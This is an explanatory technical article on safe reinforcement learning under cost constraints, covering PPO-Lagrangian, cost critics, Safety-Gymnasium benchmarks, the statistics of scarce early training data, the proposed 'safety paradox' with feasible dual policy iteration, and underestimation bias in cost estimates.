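# Safety constraints in early reinforcement learning, when data is scarce and the value function is inaccurate

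## Reinforcement learning under a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. A designer scores the outcomes, and a training algorithm makes well-scored behaviour more frequent, without anyone showing the agent the right action. Most of the early successes, in games such as Go and Dota, came in simulators, where mistakes have no consequences. An agent learning on a physical machine will make mistakes that do damage. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep that damage below a limit. This is hardest at the start of training, when the agent has little data and its estimates of danger are poor. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test tasks for the field, illustrated the goal with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having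 any.

### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) released a suite of simulated environments for research on safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small wheeled robot on a flat floor has to reach a goal, a marked circle that moves somewhere else each time the robot arrives. Eight other circles are hazards. The robot can drive straight through them, and the shortest route to the goal sometimes crosses them.

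Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the simulator rearranges the floor and starts again. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state s. For this robot the state is a list of 72 numbers: 24 readings from the robot's own motion sensors and, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, 48 distance readings that locate the goal, the hazards and a vase that carries no penalty. The agent responds with an action a, here two numbers that set the force on the left and right wheels. The policy π is the rule that turns states into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network that outputs probabilities, so the same state can lead to different actions, and this randomness is how the robot tries new things.

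Each action brings a reward. In this task, the reward is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal since the last step, plus a bonus on arrival. The algorithm adds up the rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Ji and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value function V_R(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards while the agent follows π. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises J_R(π), the average of V_R(s) over the starting states.

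### Cost, the threshold d and the cost critic

Nothing so far keeps the robot out of the hazards. A designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every step the robot spends in one. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced OpenAI's test tasks, gives two reasons against this. First, no formula converts a safety requirement into the right size of penalty before training begins. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe agent sets no safety requirement for its behaviour during training.

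They proposed to keep the two accounts separate, in a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Each step produces a cost alongside the reward, in our example 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 if it is not. J_C(π) is the expected total cost under the policy, and the problem becomes

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where a person chooses the threshold d. "Safe" in this literature therefore means within a budget. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 and added up costs over the 1,000 steps of an episode without discounting, so a robot that spends 25 steps of every episode in hazards just satisfies the constraint. Other work, such as Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *GenSafe*, defines J_C with discounting. The scales are far apart. At γ = 0.99, 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over an episode come to a discounted cost of about 2.5, and it would be a mistake to compare a discounted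 prediction directly with a limit of 25.

Cost has a value function of its own. V_C(s) is the expected discounted future cost from state s under the current policy, and Q_C(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose the robot is heading for a hazard that it will enter in 20 steps and needs ten steps to cross. If it drives on, the discounted cost of that crossing is about 7.8. If it turns away, the cost is zero. A policy that drives on half the time has V_C(s) = 3.9. The cost advantage,

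A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s),

is then +3.9 for driving on and −3.9 for turning. A positive cost advantage marks an action as more dangerous than what the policy does on average in that state, and training should make such an action rarer.

The agent has none of these values at the start, and it cannot store them in a table because, with 72 continuous inputs, it almost never meets the same state twice. Instead, a neural network called the cost critic learns to approximate V_C from the states and costs the agent has recorded, and this is the agent's only means of predicting danger. A reward critic learns to approximate V_R in the same way.

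### One epoch of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is the usual baseline in this field. It joins proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps, to an old device from constrained optimisation, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the weight on cost, and training adjusts it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of constraint violation, which rises while the agent is over budget and can fall once the agent is well inside it. The algorithm works in epochs. With the settings that Ji and colleagues used, one epoch runs like this:

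1. **Collect a batch.** The current policy drives the robot for 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes, while the program records states, actions, rewards and costs. The cost critic has no part in choosing the actions, and nothing checks an action before the robot carries it out. Any violation in this epoch happens here.
2. **Fit the critics and estimate advantages (uses the cost critic).** The batch supplies the data for fitting both critics. For each step the program also computes c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t), the gap between the cost the critic expected and the cost that one more step of experience suggests. A weighted sum of these gaps over the following steps estimates A_C. The same recipe with rewards gives A_R.
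3. **Update the policy (uses the cost critic, through A_C).** The program makes actions with a high combined advantage more likely. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, computes the combination as (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ). PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, here 0.8 to 1.2.
4. **Update the multiplier (no critic).** The program averages the measured cost per episode and sets λ to max(0, λ + η(average cost − d)), where η is a learning rate.

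OmniSafe's code updates the multiplier before the policy, whereas *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates it afterwards. In either order, the multiplier sets how much cost matters overall, and the cost critic estimates which actions are responsible for it. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same split to underwater vehicles with a power limit. It adjusts the multiplier using the average power measured in the latest batch, and uses a separate cost value function in the policy update. Bias in the cost critic passes directly into step 3, so an agent can correctly measure how far it is over budget and still penalise the wrong actions.

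The multiplier λ can also be too small early in training. Ji and colleagues started it at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035 and used the Adam optimiser, which moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update as long as the error keeps its sign. At roughly that rate, λ needs about 30 epochs, or more than half a million steps, to reach 1, where a unit of cost advantage weighs as much as a unit of reward advantage. Until then the robot trains mostly for reward. A higher starting value makes exploration safer, as Ji and colleagues note, but can keep the agent from completing the task, and OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives much the same warning. Raising the multiplier early is also of limited use until the critic has learned which actions lead into hazards.

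*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which proposed a competing method, called it an open question whether PPO-Lagrangian satisfies any worst-case guarantee on the constraint.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A designer may want the robot to stay within d once training is over. Final cost, the average cost per episode at the end of training, measures this. Someone who trains on a real machine will also want a low total cost over training, because hazards the robot enters during training do damage too. Cumulative training cost measures this total, and dividing it by the number of steps gives the cost rate. The most demanding requirement is that no violation occurs at any time. This can mean that every policy the robot runs, including the untrained one it starts with, must satisfy the constraint or, on the strictest reading, that the robot must never enter a hazard.

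One run can satisfy two of these demands and badly fail the other. For example, a robot might train for 10,000 episodes, as Ray and colleagues' wheeled robots did, with an average cost of 60 per episode for the first 2,000 and 10 after that. Its final cost of 10 is below the limit of 25. Its cumulative cost is 200,000, or 20 per episode, which is also below the limit. But for the first 2,000 episodes, its average cost is more than twice the limit.

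Ray and colleagues recommended the cost rate because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. They conceded that a much longer run can "average away" a bad beginning, and that a run with large swings in cost can score the same as a steady one. This is a serious defect in the early phase of training, where a curve of violations per epoch, the number of unsafe steps the agent takes while gathering one batch, is more informative. Violations per epoch has no agreed definition, and an author could equally count the episodes whose cost exceeds d, so the unit and the batch size need checking before two curves are compared.

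Ray and colleagues' results, averaged over 18 tasks with three random seeds each, show how far the measures diverge in practice. At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's excess over the cost limit was only 2.6 per cent of that of plain PPO, which ignores cost. Its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5 per cent of plain PPO's. Part of the difference arises because the cost rate also counts the cost that the limit permits. Still, the final figures alone would make training look much safer than it was. The constraint also reduced reward, with PPO-Lagrangian earning 24 per cent as much as plain PPO.

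### The Safety-Gymnasium tasks

The 18 tasks formed Safety Gym, which the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) counted among the most popular benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. For its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym on current simulation software and added robots and tasks, including some with camera input and some with several agents.

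Each navigation task combines a robot, a job and a level of difficulty. The robots range from Point, which can only turn and move forwards or backwards, to four-legged machines, and include the two-wheeled Car of our example. Their jobs are to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or move in a circle. Depending on the task, a robot incurs cost for entering hazards, touching fragile vases or fixed pillars, colliding with moving objects or crossing a boundary. Level 0 of the goal task has no hazards, level 1 has the eight of our example, and level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, with cost now incurred for touching the vases. In the separate velocity tasks, a simulated body earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit.

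The navigation tasks are the harder test of safety because the floor changes from episode to episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path. Ji and colleagues saw pronounced oscillations in these tasks that they did not see in the velocity tasks. On our example task, plain PPO finished with a reward of 32.6 and a cost of 58.9, and PPO-Lagrangian with a reward of 14.6 and a cost of 9.8. With the simpler Point robot on the same task, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of 37.6, above the limit of 25. These are final costs from ten evaluation runs per setting, so they do not measure how often either robot drove through hazards while it was learning. All the results come from simulation, and Ji and colleagues caution that they may transfer only partly to real safety-critical machines.

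### The circularity

To avoid the hazards, the robot needs an accurate estimate of the cost of its actions. The cost critic becomes accurate only by training on records of the robot's actions and their costs, including times when it entered a hazard. So the robot must act to learn which actions are safe, and at first it relies on a critic that has learned almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues attribute the critics' inaccuracy and the resulting harm to safety to this shortage of early data, and they propose a reduced model that needs fewer samples.

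More training does not fully remove the difficulty for an algorithm like PPO-Lagrangian, which discards each batch of data after using it. Ray and colleagues wrote that such methods "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Once an agent stops entering hazards, it also stops collecting examples of doing so. Ray and colleagues expected more from agents that keep their old data, or that learn a model of their surroundings and try dangerous actions in the model first.

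## What the first batches of data can and cannot show about cost

In the wheeled robot's first epoch, the program records 20,000 steps. From these it estimates the average cost per episode, which it uses to update the multiplier λ, and fits the cost critic, which determines where the penalty applies. The average is by far the easier of the two to estimate, but it is still uncertain after one batch.

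### Twenty episodes

Steps within an episode depend on each other, because a robot inside a hazard will probably still be inside it at the next step. The simulator rearranges the floor between episodes, so episodes are close to independent. The sample size for the average cost is therefore the number of episodes, which is 20.

Suppose that the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 40. An ordinary policy could produce this much variation. For example, a robot that avoids every hazard in 72 per cent of its episodes, and spends 89 steps in hazards in each of the others, has an average cost of 25 and a standard deviation of 40. For a batch of 20 episodes, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the batch average and the policy's true cost, is 40/√20, or about 9. If the measured average is 25, the true cost could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 43, which is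 two standard errors either way.

If a policy's true cost is 35 and the limit is 25, about one batch in eight will still have an average cost below 25 and push the multiplier λ down when it should rise. Cutting the standard error to 2.5 would take 256 episodes, or 13 batches. PPO-Lagrangian changes the policy after every batch, so those episodes would come from 13 different policies. An engineer who wants a precise figure has to freeze the policy and run the extra episodes.

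The 20 episodes provide considerably less evidence than their number of steps suggests. About 300 independent steps, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of a cost, would give the same standard error.

A record with no violations is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose the robot completes all 20 episodes without entering a hazard, and let p be the probability that an episode contains a violation. The chance of 20 clean episodes is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5 per cent at p = 0.139. The clean batch therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only violation rates above about 14 per cent. A bound of 1 per cent needs 299 clean episodes from one unchanged policy, nearly 15 batches, and a bound of 0.1 per cent needs 2,995. At the same confidence level, n clean episodes bound the rate at approximately 3/n. An agent has no such record before it starts to act, so a guarantee that covers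 the first episode has to rest on something known beforehand, such as a baseline policy.

### How much data there is for each state

The critic has to predict a cost for every state the robot might reach, rather than a single average. The early shortage of data that Zhou and colleagues describe is therefore worse for the critic than one would expect from the batch size.

One reason is the length of the horizon. At γ = 0.99, the next 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the weight in a state's discounted cost, and it takes 298 steps to reach 95 per cent. An episode of 1,000 steps has room for just over three separate stretches of that length, and the whole batch has room for about 67. Overlapping stretches can start at every step, but those that start close together contain mostly the same hazard crossings.

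A policy exactly at the limit spends 500 of the batch's 20,000 steps inside hazards. If a crossing takes ten steps, as in the earlier example, the batch contains only about 50 crossings. The critic has to learn from these how danger varies with 72 inputs, including the robot's speed, its heading and the position of every nearby hazard.

Coverage is also uneven, because the policy determines what enters the batch. The robot may record thousands of steps on open floor and only a handful in which it approaches a hazard fast and at an angle. If the policy nearly always drives on in some situation, the batch contains almost no data on turning away there, and the critic has to extrapolate from what it learned elsewhere. *MAD-TD* (2024), a study of algorithms that reuse old data heavily, found that a major cause of unstable training was wrong value estimates for actions that the current policy would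 take but the data do not contain. Adding a small amount of data generated by a learned model for those actions stabilised training on the hardest tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. This is good evidence that the gaps in the data contributed to the instability.

Bootstrapping makes a small batch harder to learn from. Instead of waiting 298 steps for the outcome, the program trains the critic to match the observed cost plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. At the start of training, that estimate comes from a network with random weights. If the initial estimates are near zero, the first target for a state 20 steps before a hazard is also near zero, even if the agent goes on to reach the hazard. With one-step targets, each pass through the data extends the hazard's effect on the estimates back by about one step.

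*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) restates a standard result about how fast repeated Bellman updates reduce the error in a value function. Replacing every estimate with its exact target leaves the largest error at most γ times as big as before, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, it takes 69 passes to guarantee that the largest error has halved. The guarantee also assumes that each pass covers every state and action, which no finite batch does.

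A target can instead add up several recorded costs and use the critic's estimate for the rest. Information about hazards then reaches earlier states faster, but the target is noisier because it depends on the random outcomes of more steps. PPO-Lagrangian's weighted sum of gaps is a compromise between speed and noise.

More training on the same batch helps only up to a point. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) splits the error of a critic trained on stored data into a part that comes from incomplete optimisation and a part that comes from having a limited amount of data. Further updates reduce only the first part, so however long the critic trains on the robot's 50 crossings, the error that comes from having only 50 remains.

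### What a low training loss proves

An engineer cannot observe the true cost value of a state during training. The program reports only the critic's loss, which measures the mismatch between each estimate and its target. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that a low loss is not a reliable sign that the critic is accurate.

Errors in neighbouring states can cancel in the mismatch between the critic's estimate and its target. If the estimate is too low by b in every state, the target is too low by γb, so the mismatch is only (1 − γ)b. At γ = 0.99, a critic that is too low by the robot's entire discounted budget of about 2.5 in every state has a mismatch of just 0.025. More generally, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that at this γ an average mismatch of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

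A uniform error like this one does little harm in PPO-Lagrangian's policy update because it shifts all cost advantages by about the same amount without changing their order. It would do much more harm in a component that compares the predicted cost itself with a limit.

Gaps in the data cause errors that vary from state to state, and these can change how actions rank by advantage. The smallest example in the paper has two states. The data contain one step, from s₀ to s₁, and nothing about what follows s₁. All true values are zero. If the critic assigns C to s₀ and C/γ to s₁, the estimate for s₀ matches its target exactly, so the loss is zero even though the estimate is wrong by C, which can be arbitrarily large. Underestimating cost is the more important error for safety. If s₁ lies at the edge of a hazard and the data stop there, a critic that predicts zero cost for both states also has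 zero loss.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by using two methods to fit value functions for fixed expert policies on five simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation directly reduces the mismatch between the estimate and its target, and can adjust both. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed while moving the estimate towards it, then updates the target. On Humanoid, with data from the noisiest version of the policy, Bellman residual minimisation ended with a mean squared mismatch of 0.07 and a value error of 63 per cent of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation ended with a much larger mismatch, 484, but its value error was 10 per cent, about a sixth as large.

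These results are for reward values in simulators without random dynamics. The loss of PPO-Lagrangian's critic is a somewhat better guide to its accuracy, because the program keeps the targets fixed, as fitted Q-evaluation does, and trains on data from the current policy. With data from the current policy, Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between mismatch and value error, provided they compared only value functions trained by the same method. So a loss that falls during a run is some evidence that the critic is improving, but the level it reaches does not show how accurate the critic is and cannot be used to rank two different algorithms.

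A better check is to run the policy again and compare the critic's predictions with the discounted costs that follow. Fujimoto and colleagues obtained their true values in a similar way. On the wheeled robot, each new batch would again contain about 67 separate long stretches, so the check and the critic are short of data at the same time.

### Overfitting to early samples

The natural response to scarce data is to reuse them. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, stores transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, whereas PPO discards them. SAC therefore needs less new experience, but its earliest data also have the most opportunities to influence the networks.

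In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 transitions, updated its networks 100,000 times on them and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more transitions. In a second experiment, they trained an agent with nine updates per step. It performed poorly, but a freshly initialised copy learned quickly when given its stored data. The first agent had therefore collected adequate data but lost the ability to learn from them.

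Periodically reinitialising some or all of the network layers while keeping the replay buffer raised SAC's typical score on the DeepMind Control tasks from 501 to 656.

The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later shift away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards causes that researchers can measure inside the network, such as units that stop responding or weights that grow too large. One experiment again suggests bootstrapping as a cause. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the critic and the number of transitions in each update. With small critics, using more transitions per update lowered the error on training data, but the error on held-out transitions stopped falling or rose.

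Fu and colleagues then trained a second critic only to copy the first one's targets. When a small network supplied the targets, the second critic did badly on held-out transitions, whatever its own size. They concluded that the error came mainly from poor targets and much less from memorised samples. The loss could therefore fall while the critic became worse on everything outside the buffer.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied a related failure, in which the critic's estimates grow without limit. They used deliberately fragile critics in SAC, with eight times the usual width and without the normalisation that keeps such networks stable. On a simulated walking robot with four updates per step, 31 of 64 runs diverged within 80,000 steps. Early growth in the estimates helped predict which runs would diverge soonest. In 78 per cent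 of comparable pairs, the run whose estimates grew faster between steps 5,000 and 15,000 diverged first. On a four-legged robot, the figure was 98 per cent.

The number of inactive units did not indicate whether a critic could still learn, since critics on another task kept learning with more than three quarters of their units inactive. On the walking task, the estimates of standard-size critics stayed bounded over 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step, so the divergence rates in this stress test do not apply to ordinary settings.

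All of this evidence comes from reward critics, and PPO-Lagrangian is less exposed to its earliest data than SAC is. But the Lagrangian version of SAC trains a cost critic from a replay buffer in the same way. The cost critic may fare worse than a reward critic because most recorded costs are zero. Monitoring the early growth of the estimates takes little extra computation, since the program already computes them at every update.

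### The safety paradox

Collecting more data eases most of these problems, but not the shortage of unsafe examples that develops once an agent avoids hazards. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that this shortage undermines safety late in training. As the policy becomes safer, violations become rarer in the data, the agent's estimate of danger becomes less accurate, and the policy becomes less safe again. They call this the safety paradox and contrast it with tasks where rewards are rare, in which success produces more of the examples the agent needs.

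Their setting is stricter than a cost budget, since the constraint must hold at every step. In place of the cost value function they mainly study a quantity called the constraint decay function,

F(x) = E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps from state x to the first violation. F is close to 1 when a violation is imminent, and it is 0 when no violation ever occurs. A certain violation 20 steps ahead gives 0.99^20, or about 0.82. To estimate F, the agent can run K independent trajectories from x and average γ^N.

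Their first theorem limits the expected relative error of this estimate F̂. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of N, it reads

E[|F̂ − F| / F] ≤ |ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ.

With γ = 0.99 and K = 20, if violations come after 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the first term is 0.045 and the second is 0.067, so the limit is about 0.11. For a safer policy with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 80, the terms are 0.18 and 4.8, so the limit is about 5, or 500 per cent. Nearly all of the increase comes from the second term, where σ² is sixteen times larger and γ^μ falls from 0.61 to 0.13.

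The theorem applies only where μ and σ are finite, which means that a violation is certain to happen eventually from the state in question. It does not cover a robot that clips a hazard in one run out of a hundred and never does in the others.

A second theorem is meant to show that a safer policy has a larger σ. It assumes limits on how far the robot can move in one step and on how strongly the early and late parts of its path are correlated. It also assumes that both policies move closer to a violation with probability at least one half, because, as Yang and colleagues explain, violations would not otherwise occur in finite time. But this restricts the result to policies that move towards a violation at different speeds, and excludes those that reliably turn away, which safe reinforcement learning is meant to produce.

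The paper's worked example, a random walk towards a forbidden point L steps away, also miscalculates the variance of the total time to reach that point. The total time is a sum of L independent stages, so its variance is L times the variance of one stage, but the paper multiplies by L² instead. For a walk that steps towards a point ten places away with probability 0.6, the correct standard deviation is 35 steps, while the paper's formula gives 110. The paper's conclusion about the direction of the effect still holds. If the probability falls to 0.55, the mean rises from 50 to 100 steps and the standard deviation from 35 to 99.

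A larger problem with the argument is that an upper bound on an error can grow without the error growing. The second term of the bound does not contain K, so for the safer policy the bound stays near 4.8 however many trajectories the agent collects. But the estimate is a plain average, and its error shrinks towards zero as K rises. The table compares the bound with the expected error if N followed a gamma distribution, a common model for waiting times.

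| Mean and standard deviation of N | Trajectories K | Theorem's limit on relative error | Expected relative error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 200 and 80 | 20 | 5.0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 200 and 80 | 2,000 | 4.8 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 800 and 320 | 20 | about 32,000 | about 0.5 | 0.003 |

The relative error grows as the policy becomes safer, because its divisor, F, becomes small, but it grows far more slowly than the limit. The absolute error stays the same between the first two rows and then falls. The absolute error is arguably the one that matters, because Yang and colleagues' algorithm treats a state as safe when the estimate is below a fixed cut-off of 0.1.

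The paradox may still occur with a neural network. The theorem assumes the agent has K fresh trajectories from the state being evaluated, whereas a critic must estimate values for all states from scattered data. If one run in a hundred from some state ends in a hazard, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 runs will include no hazard, leaving the network no local example to learn from. But this is a problem of data coverage, and experiments are needed to establish it.

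### Feasible dual policy iteration

Yang and colleagues address this by collecting violations on purpose. Their method, feasible dual policy iteration, trains the ordinary (primal) policy alongside a dual policy that maximises the chance of an early violation. When the critic classes more than 95 per cent of states as safe, on a running average, the dual policy starts collecting half of the data. The total number of steps stays the same.

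The two policies visit different states, so the program has to correct for the difference when it combines their data. It weights each step from the dual policy by the probability that the primal policy would have taken the same actions up to that point, divided by the dual policy's probability of taking them. This weight is a product of one ratio per step, and over many steps it easily shrinks to zero, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the two policies close to each other. In their pictures of the goal task, the primal policy steers around the hazards and the dual policy follows a nearby path straight through them.

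Replaying the rare violations more often cannot create examples that the agent never collected. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* gives some further reason not to do it. In its analysis, sampling all stored transitions equally often gives the lowest statistical error, although favouring transitions that resemble the current policy's behaviour can speed up the fitting.

The experiments cover 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two million steps per run, five random seeds and a cost limit of zero. The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm without the dual policy. These are the average costs per episode over the last tenth of training:

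| Task | Without the dual policy | With the dual policy |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| Point robot, push | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the goal task, the reward hardly changed, at 25.8 with the dual policy and 26.5 without it. PPO-Lagrangian, trained under the same zero limit, finished with a cost of 5.55 and a reward of 3.8. The gain on the goal task is clear, but on the push task the spread between seeds is larger than the difference. An algorithm that just subtracts a penalty for violations did slightly better on the push task, with a cost of 0.38.

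On eight tasks, Yang and colleagues also varied how readily the dual policy takes over. Moving the trigger from 98 per cent to 95 and then to 90 lowered the average cost from 0.7 per cent of plain PPO's to 0.3 and then 0.1. At 50 per cent, the cost rose to 2 per cent of PPO's, which they attribute to the growing mismatch between the mixed data and the primal policy. This pattern supports their account better than a single comparison would, because a moderate increase in deliberate violations went with a safer final policy.

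The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Yang and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with the outcomes of recorded trajectories on four tasks, using 100,000 states, and the errors were more tightly centred on zero with the dual policy. They measured this only after training had converged, so the result doesn't show whether a critic's error rises during a run as its policy becomes safer, which is the claimed paradox. Part of the gain could also come from better coverage in general, since the dual policy takes the robot to places it would otherwise not visit, and they did not test a second policy that explores without seeking hazards. The algorithm without the dual policy already reached a cost below 1 per episode on the goal task, so the paradox did not stop it from becoming quite safe.

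The shortage of unsafe examples depends on the cost threshold and is most severe when the designer allows no violations. With d = 25, a robot at its limit still spends 2.5 per cent of its steps in hazards, so it keeps supplying examples. Yang and colleagues found that, without the dual policy, violating steps made up less than 1 per cent of the replay buffer in nearly all tasks.

The dual policy lowered the final cost but led to more violations during training, which raised the cumulative training cost. In most tasks, the share of violating steps in the buffer was about ten times higher with the dual policy. The buffer could hold two million steps, the length of an entire run, so this share is also roughly how often the robot violated the constraint during training. Each percentage point is 20,000 unsafe steps over a full run.

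Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish training in a simulator, where only the final policy has to be safe, from learning in the real world, where every intermediate policy has to be safe too. They place their method in the first category. For a robot that learns in the real world, they suggest methods that allow violations inside a known or learned model of the environment but forbid them in the environment itself.

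## How errors in the cost estimate become violations

An inaccurate cost critic is only one reason a policy may violate the constraint during training. The untrained policy may already be unsafe. The critic may assign a low cost to a dangerous action. An update may change the policy so much that the old batch no longer reflects the new policy's behavior. The Lagrange multiplier λ may still be small when the cost exceeds the limit. In an ordinary run of PPO-Lagrangian, several of these can happen in the same epoch.

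### The untrained policy

The robot drives its first 20,000 steps before the program has fitted a critic or changed λ, so no change to the learning algorithm can affect how many of those steps are unsafe. If the untrained policy averages 60 unsafe steps per episode, the first batch of 20 episodes contains 1,200, while a limit of 25 per episode allows 500.

Even a perfect critic would not end the violations in the next epoch. Suppose the untrained policy drives on towards a hazard half the time, and the critic correctly ranks this as the worse action from the first epoch. If each update cuts the probability of driving on by 20 per cent, the most that PPO encourages, it takes 11 updates to fall below 5 per cent, and by then the robot has taken 220,000 steps. This assumes that λ is already large enough for cost to decide the direction of the update. With Ji and colleagues' settings, λ is too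 small for that in the first epochs.

How unsafe an untrained policy is depends on the task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a four-legged robot that earns reward for running in a wide circle but incurs cost outside a narrower safe region. With an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, the robot roughly satisfied the constraint until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply. The untrained policy was harmless because it could not run, so its low cost was no evidence that later policies would be safe.

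In theory, one version of Achiam and colleagues' algorithm keeps every policy within the cost limit, but only if the first policy is within it. Interior-point methods, which add a penalty that grows steeply as the policy nears the limit, typically require the same. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, warn that this requirement may be a problem when agents are randomly initialised or cost estimates are noisy.

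### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose an agent compares several actions in one state. Action i has a true cost Q_i, and the critic's estimate of it is Q_i + ε_i, where the error ε_i is zero on average. The agent prefers the action with the lowest estimate. For any action j, the lowest estimate is at most Q_j + ε_j. Taking averages on both sides gives E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ Q_j, and since this holds for every j,

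E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q.

Although each estimate is unbiased, choosing the lowest one introduces a bias, because its error tends to be negative. If four actions have the same true cost and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate is too low by 1.03 on average. The average is 0.56 with two actions and 1.54 with ten.

The bias shrinks quickly as the difference between the actions' true costs grows. With two actions whose true costs are three standard deviations apart, it is only about 0.01. In the earlier example, driving on has a cost of 7.8 and turning away has a cost of zero, so errors of size 1 would rarely hide the hazard. The inequality matters when the errors are large compared with the differences between actions, as they usually are when the critic has seen little data.

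Bootstrapping then spreads the error to other states. In Q-learning, an algorithm that always assumes the best-looking next action, the target for a state and action is c + γ min Q_C(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state. An estimate that is too low at s′ therefore lowers the target one step earlier. If every minimum adds an error of b to the error it inherits, the total error B satisfies B = γ(b + B), so

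B = γb / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the accumulated error is 99b. If every state has four equally costly actions and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimates end up too low by about 1.02, or two fifths of the robot's discounted budget of 2.5. After ten passes, the error has reached only about a tenth of its final size. The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent at every pass, which is not true of a neural network trained repeatedly on the same batch.

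*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) attributes training violations mainly to underestimated cost. An agent that underestimates cost mistakes high-reward, high-cost actions for safe ones.

PPO-Lagrangian's critic, however, estimates the current policy's cost from that policy's own data, without taking a minimum over actions when it computes a target. For algorithms of this family, Gao and colleagues adapt a second argument from work on reward critics, which compares a policy updated with the estimated costs to one updated with the true costs. Suppose the estimates are on average no higher than the truth for the policy updated with true costs. Then, if the step is small, the same holds for the policy updated with estimates. The argument depends heavily on that premise, which zero-mean noise would satisfy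 with equality but a critic that started out too high would not satisfy.

The argument also assumes that the update minimises cost. PPO-Lagrangian's update weighs cost against reward, so it selects for low cost estimates only in proportion to λ. Take the four equally costly actions again, give them equal true rewards, and add independent errors of size 1 to the reward estimates as well. An agent that picks the action with the best estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost ends up with a cost estimate that is too low by

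1.03 λ / √(1 + λ²).

This is 0.73 at λ = 1, 0.10 at λ = 0.1 and 0.001 at λ = 0.001, the starting value that Ji and colleagues used. So in the first epochs, such an agent enters hazards mainly because cost has almost no weight in its updates. The selection of actions whose costs are underestimated becomes important later, once λ has grown.

### Estimated cost against true cost

Gao and colleagues tested whether Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method with a more responsive multiplier, underestimate cost. At points during training, they compared the critic's cost estimates with true values, which they obtained by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaging the discounted costs. Both algorithms underestimated cost consistently and significantly across several environments.

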